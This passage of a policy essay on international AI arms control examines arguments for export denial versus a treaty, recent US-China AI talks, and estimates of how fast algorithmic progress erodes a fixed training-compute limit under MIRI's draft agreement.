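Some opponents of AI arms control want to restrict the same inputs without a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should unilaterally deny these inputs to China, as well as to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

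Much of their argument is political. They expect China to sign an agreement, ignore it and benefit while American courts hold American companies to its terms. They also think China favors restrictions because it is behind and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. Their historical example is Germany after the First World War, when other governments knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on visible data centers, since finding a violation is useless if nobody responds, but it would be just as serious for a treaty on models.

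Dodge and Hochberg's technical argument is that AI has nothing for inspectors to count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no visible change in anyone's inventory. They say countries compete over model weights, engineers, electricity and computing time on chips, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument still needs an answer, but the section is a poor source for facts about the industry.

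The legal brief and the phishing campaign show why it is hard to regulate a model by its uses. They could equally well support a limit on inputs, since they don't show that chips are impossible to count. Weights and engineers are hard to cap, but chips and electricity are much easier, and Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on this. They want the United States and its allies to restrict lithography tools, advanced packaging, finished chips, cloud access and even chips already in circulation. Officials would have to identify these goods, know who has them and keep them from the wrong buyers. Treaty inspectors would have to do many of the same things.

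Dodge and Hochberg argue that smuggling and rented cloud computing prove nobody could enforce a treaty. If so, the same leaks undermine their own plan. A treaty might allow inspectors into Chinese data centers to look for smuggled chips, whereas a government that relies on denial can watch its exports and press its allies but cannot send inspectors.

Denial does have one advantage in that it doesn't need the rival's consent. The United States can stop a sale on its own authority, while a treaty works only if China admits inspectors and keeps admitting them. Dodge and Hochberg's reliance on industrial chokepoints therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that governments can control production and sales where the suppliers are in friendly countries. To verify how chips are used inside a rival's territory, or to count the chips the rival makes for itself, governments need access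 that only the rival can grant.

The two policies also have different purposes. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to advance as fast as possible while China falls behind. Even if denial worked perfectly, it would not limit what American developers built, which is half of what MIRI wants an agreement to prevent.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed in their AI talks to any limits on chips, data centers, electricity or training runs. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American account, in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel'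 for AI incidents* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence", but the arrangement is much the same in both.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) treats these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They include no verification or enforcement. Such measures can become more permanent, but slowly. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to establish permanent centers for reducing nuclear risk until 1987.

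The incident channel would also alert governments later than the warning system in Daley's agreement, under which each government would hear about a large training run before the model existed. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one trigger for the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Governments would then hear about the incident after a model had caused it.

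Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI and a direct way to raise the alarm about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網.

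The United States has continued to restrict inputs on its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. The rules address Chinese organizations that rent computing power in overseas data centers instead of buying the chips. They are much closer to what Dodge and Hochberg recommend than to MIRI's agreement or Daley's. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

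## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed training limit?

How long a limit in FLOP lasts depends mostly on one number. Call it g, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that needs C FLOP today will need

C / g^t

after t years. If a treaty sets its limit at L, somewhere below C, a lawful run can produce the capability after

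t = log(C/L) / log(g)

years. Suppose negotiators leave a tenfold margin, so that the capability they fear takes ten times as much compute as they allow. At g = 3 the margin lasts about 2.1 years, and at g = 60 it lasts less than seven months. A hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, because the erosion compounds.

The main published estimates of g, from about 3 to about 60, measure somewhat different things, and all of them have serious problems.

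### How researchers estimate g

Most estimates of algorithmic progress use models that developers have released. For each model, a researcher needs the training compute, the release date and a measure of its ability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The datasets are therefore small, and the results depend heavily on how the researcher fills the gaps.

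The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to 3. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of about 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold. Bengio and colleagues quote much the same range, two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. A later calculation with updated data gave a far wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate's main weakness today is that it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

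Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind arrived at 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at families of models whose developer had used the same recipe at several sizes, so that mainly the compute varied. With k in hand they could work out b for other models and see how quickly it rose among the most capable ones. It rose by about 0.30 a year, and k was about 0.17. With natural logarithms, e^(0.30/0.17) gives a fall in required compute of roughly six times a year.

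The weakest part of the estimate is k, because only three model families had enough data to measure it. All three were versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The first two gave rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the researchers could not explain why. They put the full range at 1 to 50. If extra compute helps only a little, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement, so a small error in k makes a large difference to g. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, they got a rate of 2.7. That method tends to underestimate the rate, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, and it attributes some of the algorithms' gains to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20.

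The highest of the three estimates comes from a more direct method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI compared models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's figures for their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. After also considering other people's work, he estimates 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

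In Scher's analysis, the training compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year. The method uses the model trained with the least compute at each level, so one underestimate of a model's compute can set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Scher also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the apparent drop in training compute comes from using more compute on each answer.

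As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on tests. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year or more, but this estimate comes from a single pair of models. The newer model also cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

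### Did a few wasteful models produce the result?

A commenter on Scher's post objected that two models drove his result, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a wasteful model is the first to reach some score, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough even if its methods are ordinary. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

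Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He had also removed the record-setting models one at a time. Whichever one he removed, eight of the nine lines he tested still fell at least sevenfold a year.

The commenter withdrew the claim that these models were driving the result, but thought the drop from 57 to 44 was large for two data points and preferred the median. The commenter still thought the method gave too high a number, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested that suspicion and found that models did slightly better on benchmarks that developers publicize than on ones they don't, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

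By the end of the exchange, Scher and the commenter had similar predictions. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one efficient model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Both thought 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress. The exchange is a good reason to use Scher's estimate of 16-fold rather than his 60-fold, but not to lower it to 3-fold or 6-fold.

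### Catching up and going further

Much of the remaining gap may exist because Scher set out to measure what he calls catch-up, not progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is how much the most capable models improve through better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is reachable, may have learned how the first developer reached it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs.

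Frontier progress is harder to measure. Working out how much more efficient today's methods are than those of 2012 requires knowing what a developer in 2012 could have done with today's compute, and those training runs never happened. Researchers usually estimate the results by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

Which rate matters for a treaty depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they want to keep an existing capability away from other developers, they should use the catch-up rate. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty can do something dangerous, and the treaty then forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. A lawful run could match the old model after about 1.7 years at Scher's median rate, compared with 4.2 years at g = 3. If the parties want to prevent something no model can do yet, the frontier rate is the better guide, because developers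 have no model with that capability to learn from. The estimate of 6 is closer to the frontier rate, since it tracks the most capable models and excludes those known to have been trained on another model's outputs.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, algorithmic progress would probably follow the catch-up rate first and the frontier rate later. The treaty's limit is below the training compute of many existing models, so developers working within it would start by catching up. Once they had matched the best models from before the treaty, they would have nobody left to copy, and progress should slow down. Using only the frontier rate would therefore underestimate how quickly the limit weakens in the first few years.

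Negotiators should also distinguish the computation needed to train a model from the computation needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates efficiency progress at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This estimate mainly concerns inference, so its low value offers limited reassurance about a limit on training. Its primary source used the prices of open-weight models to infer that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli then pooled this with three estimates based on training. Negotiators need the training rate to design a limit on training, and Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

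Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the benchmark paper, gave his best guess of the rate in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His guess was about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and he warned that it might change from day to day. Unlike the older estimates, it is meant to include all of post-training, on which developers publish very little. For a simpler estimate, Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but does much worse on a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores on that test rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, he gets a rate between 2 and 5.

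| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | About 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2–200 |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, a personal guess | About 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | About 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

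The ranges are not comparable because some are statistical intervals, some are personal judgments, and Scher's is for his overall estimate of 20. Still, every central figure for training is 3 or more, so the true rate could be close to 1 only if the estimates shared a large error.

### How much of the gain comes from better data?

Ho thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name for what these studies measure. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He suggests that most of the improvement may have come from data. Developers once trained on largely uncurated web text, but now they filter it, pay for new material and use AI models to generate more, aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge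 AI, one supplier of such data, has had revenue of over a billion dollars.

Ho isn't sure this explains everything. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that a few methods save more compute in larger runs, which may also explain part of the fast progress.

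*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post by someone who admits to having no experience training language models, is more sceptical. It estimates that core training methods have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This excludes the transformer itself and a later correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of data.

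The post's test case is nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. The post splits this into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Only the algorithms and data reduced the FLOP needed. The split is guesswork, but if it is roughly right, they reduced it 40-fold in total, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is well below the other estimates, but it describes one very small model.

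Better data lowers C just as a better algorithm does, so the formula for a treaty stays the same. But negotiators would have to control different things, because a ban on research into training algorithms would not stop a company from hiring biologists to write practice problems for its models. Data can also spread unevenly. Anyone can copy a public dataset, while a company that keeps its data private may have a higher g than its competitors.

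Some of the measured gain also comes from how researchers count compute. When one model writes training data for another, they usually count only the compute used to train the second model, which understates the total. Including the compute used to write the data, as the EU's AI Act does, would lower the measured rate at which a fixed limit weakens.

### A limit of 10^24 FLOP after five years

Suppose a dangerous capability needs exactly 10^24 FLOP today, which is the limit in MIRI's draft. To keep the capability just out of reach, the parties would have to divide the limit by g every year. The table shows what the limit would be after five years and how long one H100 would take to reach it at half its peak 8-bit rate, the speed MIRI assumes. At that speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to reach the original limit. The last column shows when the capability would need less than 10^22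 FLOP, the threshold below which MIRI's draft requires no permission.

| g | Limit needed after five years | Time for one H100 to reach it | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 10^21 (243 times lower) | 48 days | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^20 (7,776 times lower) | 36 hours | 2.6 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10^17 (about a million times lower) | 16 minutes | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.3 × 10^15 (about 780 million times lower) | About 1 second | 1.1 |

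The five-year figures for the rates of 16 and 60 are not believable as forecasts, because it isn't reasonable to expect one chip to train a dangerous model in a second. Scher's data cover about two and a half years, during which developers learned to build reasoning models. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, and developers can't make the same discovery every year. Of the rates in the table, only the rate of 3 comes from more than a decade of data.

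The last column is harder to dismiss, because a high rate would need to last only a year or two. At g = 16, twenty months after the treaty began, people who needed no permission would have access to a capability that only a banned run could have produced at the start.

The parties would also have to choose a schedule for lowering the limit without knowing g. Suppose they cut the limit threefold every year and g is actually 6. The limit would be twice as high as it should be after one year, and 32 times as high after five. If they cut it sixfold every year and g is actually 3, after five years they would forbid runs that use as little as 1/32 of the compute the dangerous capability needs.

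### Smaller runs and more people

Correctly lowering the limit would not make legal models worse than they were in the treaty's first year, because the methods that let smaller training runs reach the dangerous capability also improve everything else people can train with the same compute. But each cut brings many more people under the treaty.

MIRI's figure for the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run is a million dollars. At the same prices, a run at the five-year limit would cost about $4,000 if g = 3 and about $130 if g = 6. Mostly companies, governments and well-funded laboratories can spend a million dollars on a run, but a student could afford $130. Inspectors could examine each of the 50 to 100 models that were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, but they could not examine every $130 run. Nearly all of those runs would be harmless, and inspectors could not tell from the outside which one was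 dangerous.

Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave undeclared, 16 H100s, would need two years to produce the dangerous capability today. Once that capability needs one-sixteenth of the compute, a single H100 could produce it in the same time. That would happen after about two and a half years at g = 3, a year and a half at g = 6 and eight months at g = 60. To keep the same margin beyond that point, the parties would have to register individual AI chips. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

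Long before then, the clusters would be too small for satellites to find. One H100 in an office uses less electricity than a kettle.

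## Would algorithms keep improving if chips were limited?

The formula for how long a training limit lasts assumes that a treaty would not affect g, the yearly fall in the compute that a capability needs. But researchers find better methods by running experiments on the chips that a treaty would limit. If those experiments have to be large, a limit on chips also slows the progress that would erode the limit. If a handful of chips is enough, methods will keep improving at close to the old rate, and the parties will have to restrict research as well.

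A method that saves more compute in large runs than in small ones doesn't necessarily take a large experiment to discover, and vice versa, though people on both sides of this dispute tend to conflate the two properties. The transformer saves far more compute in large runs, yet its inventors developed it on one machine with eight chips.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that AI training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to work out which improvements produced that gain and how much each contributed.

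They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher changes one component of a model and measures how that changes the compute needed to reach the same loss. In a small transformer, most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before the transformer, but the complete modern design gained only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts for each piece of text brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

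The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers. In both, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. From those exponents, the factor by which a transformer cuts the compute of an LSTM run of C FLOP grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

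Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage, which makes that advantage "scale-dependent". A modern transformer and one with older components had almost the same exponent, so the later refinements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about five times bigger and use only about twice as much data. Later work on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. This correction saves a larger share of compute in larger runs. It is unclear how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

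Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, the product of a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 from everything else. The first two depend on scale and together make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than chips improved over a similar period.

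The estimate relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scales where the large gains appear. When the MIT team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that finding is more reliable than the estimated total.

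### What a fixed limit would shut out

A training limit stops the largest runs from growing, so the efficiency gains that come from making them larger stop growing too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates the effect using an earlier version of the MIT figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had been frozen at 10^18 FLOP.

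Over eight years, that is the difference between a g of about 3.5 and a g of about 1.9. At 1.9, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall to 10^22 in about seven years, compared with 4.2 years at g = 3. Even 1.9 may be too high, since most of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the transformer, which developers can do only once.

Because the gains from new methods depend on scale, a hidden run on a few chips also benefits less from them than a run in a large data center. If the parties lowered their limit every year, each cut would bring the largest allowed run down to a scale where methods had improved more slowly. Using the same g for runs of every size, down to a single H100, would therefore overstate the danger from the smallest runs.

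A treaty would benefit less from this than Forethought suggests. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated their large gains, so lawful developers would keep every efficiency gain in the study. They would lose only the methods that start to help above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody knows how good those are.

The other reason is that the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain Scher's fast rates, which come from 2023 to 2025, long after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. Negotiators need the rate relative to current methods at a fixed amount of compute, which a long historical average doesn't provide.

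### A smaller test from Chicago

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) had reached a similar view in May 2025. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used earlier publications to estimate how much training compute each of seven well-known advances saves, and judged whether each advance helps at every scale or mainly at large ones.

| Advance | What it does | Saving in training compute | Where it helps |
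|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the words in a text to one another in parallel | 20–50× | Mainly large runs |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | 7–11× | Mainly large runs |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the others | 4.8–7× | Mainly large runs |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory needed to run a model | None | Mainly large runs |
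| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of words | 1.7× | All runs |
| Layer normalization | Keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.67× | All runs |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | None, but training is 2–4× faster | All runs |

They then tested five of these in two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Together, the three methods that should help everywhere made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient and the larger one 1.8 times as efficient. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient and, by the study's figures, made little difference to the larger one's efficiency.

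This is weak support for the theory. The team had no money for large runs. It also did not test mixture of experts or compare the transformer with an older design, though the transformer and mixture of experts together account for most of the claimed gain. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, yet the savings that were supposed to be independent of scale shrank by half from the smaller to the larger. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model. That should count as a saving under the study's own definition, but the study reports a small drop in efficiency for both. The MIT experiments cover a much wider range of compute and test the transformer directly, so they deserve more weight.

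### Ideas that needed few chips

Neither study shows that researchers need large experiments to find good ideas. Sanderson and colleagues say that their categories describe the scale at which a method helps, and that researchers may well discover it at a smaller scale.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into the experiments in each original publication. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which owners would not have to declare under MIRI's draft, could repeat all of them in about 42 minutes at the rate MIRI assumes.

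Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because many of them were faster ways to do the same mathematics and the researchers only had to check the speed. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s but hardly any FLOP. A limit on cluster size, but not one on FLOP, would have stopped that work.

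These figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method works in large models, and whatever companies keep secret. They also come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips, and researchers with fewer chips would probably have used less compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, Barnett finds that the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median for such innovations would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Limits at that level might begin to slow research. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so the trend doesn't prove that they need that many.

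A limit on chips would probably do the most harm after discovery, when researchers must decide which of many promising ideas will work in a large model. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the XLab study by one of its members, Josephson (2025) reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to identify methods that would look useless on a few chips.

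Both could be right, but for a treaty, how much compute these medium-sized experiments use matters more than which side is right. A hundred H100s could test a great many ideas while staying far below 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require those chips to be in a declared facility, and the developer would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold that a single run on all hundred chips would pass after about 28 hours. Inspectors could therefore slow this kind of work, but only by refusing permission for runs that are harmless in themselves.

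### Better data doesn't follow the same pattern

The MIT and XLab experiments held the training data fixed and left out post-training, though improvements in both may account for much of the recent progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that even the success of reinforcement learning on reasoning was largely due to data. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward and learns nothing, so reinforcement learning began to work only once models could sometimes succeed.

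Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably helps large models more, because small ones succeed too rarely and stop improving sooner, but it concedes that nobody has measured this properly. Data filtering may help small runs more. In a study Forethought cites, filtering out poor text improved small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, better filtering would help most in the small runs that a low compute limit allows.

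Distillation also works well at small scale. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, while using about 3 percent as much training compute. BERT had to be trained first, but under a treaty, models to distill from would already exist.

Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. A limit on chips would therefore probably reduce g, but not all the way to 1.9, because developers could keep improving their data.

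### One run or all the chips

Whether a limit applies to experiments depends on how the limit is worded. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
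|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These figures measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP. The estimates are also rough, and MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent without one family of video models. But final runs clearly account for less than half of the spending at all three companies.

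A cap on single runs applies directly to that smaller part. A company that could no longer train its next big model could continue most of its research if each experiment stayed below the limit, and could use the chips set aside for the big run for more experiments. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. At the rate MIRI assumes, those chips could complete about 600,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. MIRI's rule would require approval for the larger experiments, but not for thousands of smaller ones.

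A cap on all chips makes experiments compete with final training runs and paying customers for computing power. Developers seem to need experiments even when they can copy from rivals. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A freeze on new chip production would take effect slowly, though, because developers could expand their research for years by taking over chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth slowed.

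### When models do the research

The discussion so far assumes that people come up with the ideas, but AI companies are racing to automate AI research, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*. MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models, so a laboratory could use thousands of copies of one to work on better training methods without starting a forbidden training run.

In the model researchers usually apply to this question, the outcome depends on how much extra research effort improves efficiency. Progress speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, because each round of improvement then supports a larger one. With less than a doubling, the improvements shrink and the feedback loop dies out. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Some are based on an assumed efficiency gain of only threefold a year, and a faster rate would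 make a self-sustaining loop look more likely.

But the evidence on scale suggests that limiting chips would slow algorithmic progress. Copies of a model can supply ideas, but testing those ideas takes chips, and the companies' spending suggests that testing is already the expensive part. Josephson argues that the speed at which AI systems could improve themselves depends on how easily they find methods that help only at large scale, and that such methods are rare and hard to verify. A chip limit would make them even harder to verify. Automated researchers might get around this by choosing better experiments, and Epoch AI calls the empirical case for a compute bottleneck shaky.

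A lack of data could also slow progress. A common argument is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job before it could take over most work, and that collecting them would take years. Forethought looked for strong bottlenecks of this kind in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and concluded that they would slow the acceleration of AI progress without stopping it. That analysis isn't about a world with limited chips, where experiments would be scarce as well as data.

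A loop that eventually stalls could still weaken a treaty. If automated research brought one extra tenfold gain in efficiency before stalling, it would immediately use up a tenfold safety margin that would otherwise have lasted about two years at g = 3.

### Could a treaty restrict the research itself?

Barnett would restrict much of the same research as MIRI's draft, including methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. He thinks governments will probably need some restriction like this if they want to hold back AI for more than a few months.

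Forethought partly disagrees. If most past gains depended on growing compute, a firm limit on the size of training runs would do more by itself than MIRI assumed, and a research ban would be less necessary. By the same reasoning, a research ban is a poor substitute for a limit on compute, and is more likely to work when experiments stay small. A proposal called AI 2040 would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing the search for better algorithms, but scale-dependent methods become harder to miss as runs grow. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

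Even then, a ban aimed at algorithms would miss much of the work on data. Governments could in principle ban that work too, but much of it also helps with narrow, harmless models.

MIRI's drafters would check compliance partly by interviewing the few people who can do such research. Barnett adds that rivals would probably notice if a government recruited many of these researchers into a secret program, but that researchers could also move to countries that refuse to take part. A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centers may also refuse to open its classified research. Even if it had no secret program, its rivals would have no way to confirm that.

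This is a poor way to verify limits compared with counting chips. It might detect a program with hundreds of well-known researchers, but it would probably miss five people with eight H100s. About half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more hardware than that.

If AI systems did the research, inspectors would lose their most effective method, which is monitoring the researchers. Inspectors can interview people and notice when they disappear from public life, but they couldn't track copies of a model that way. The parties would instead have to monitor what the chips were running. Barnett describes two ways to do this, detecting forbidden kinds of work or confirming that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters that could run a capable model, and inspectors looking for forbidden work would have to distinguish a model improving a training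 method from one writing ordinary software.

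## Does running a model for longer get around a limit on training?

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes two ways running a model for longer could weaken a training limit. A model trained below the limit might perform like one trained above it if given enough computation per task. Developers could also use these improved answers to train the next model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests both arguments against public data. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow with MIRI's governance team, and his conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

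### More work on each task

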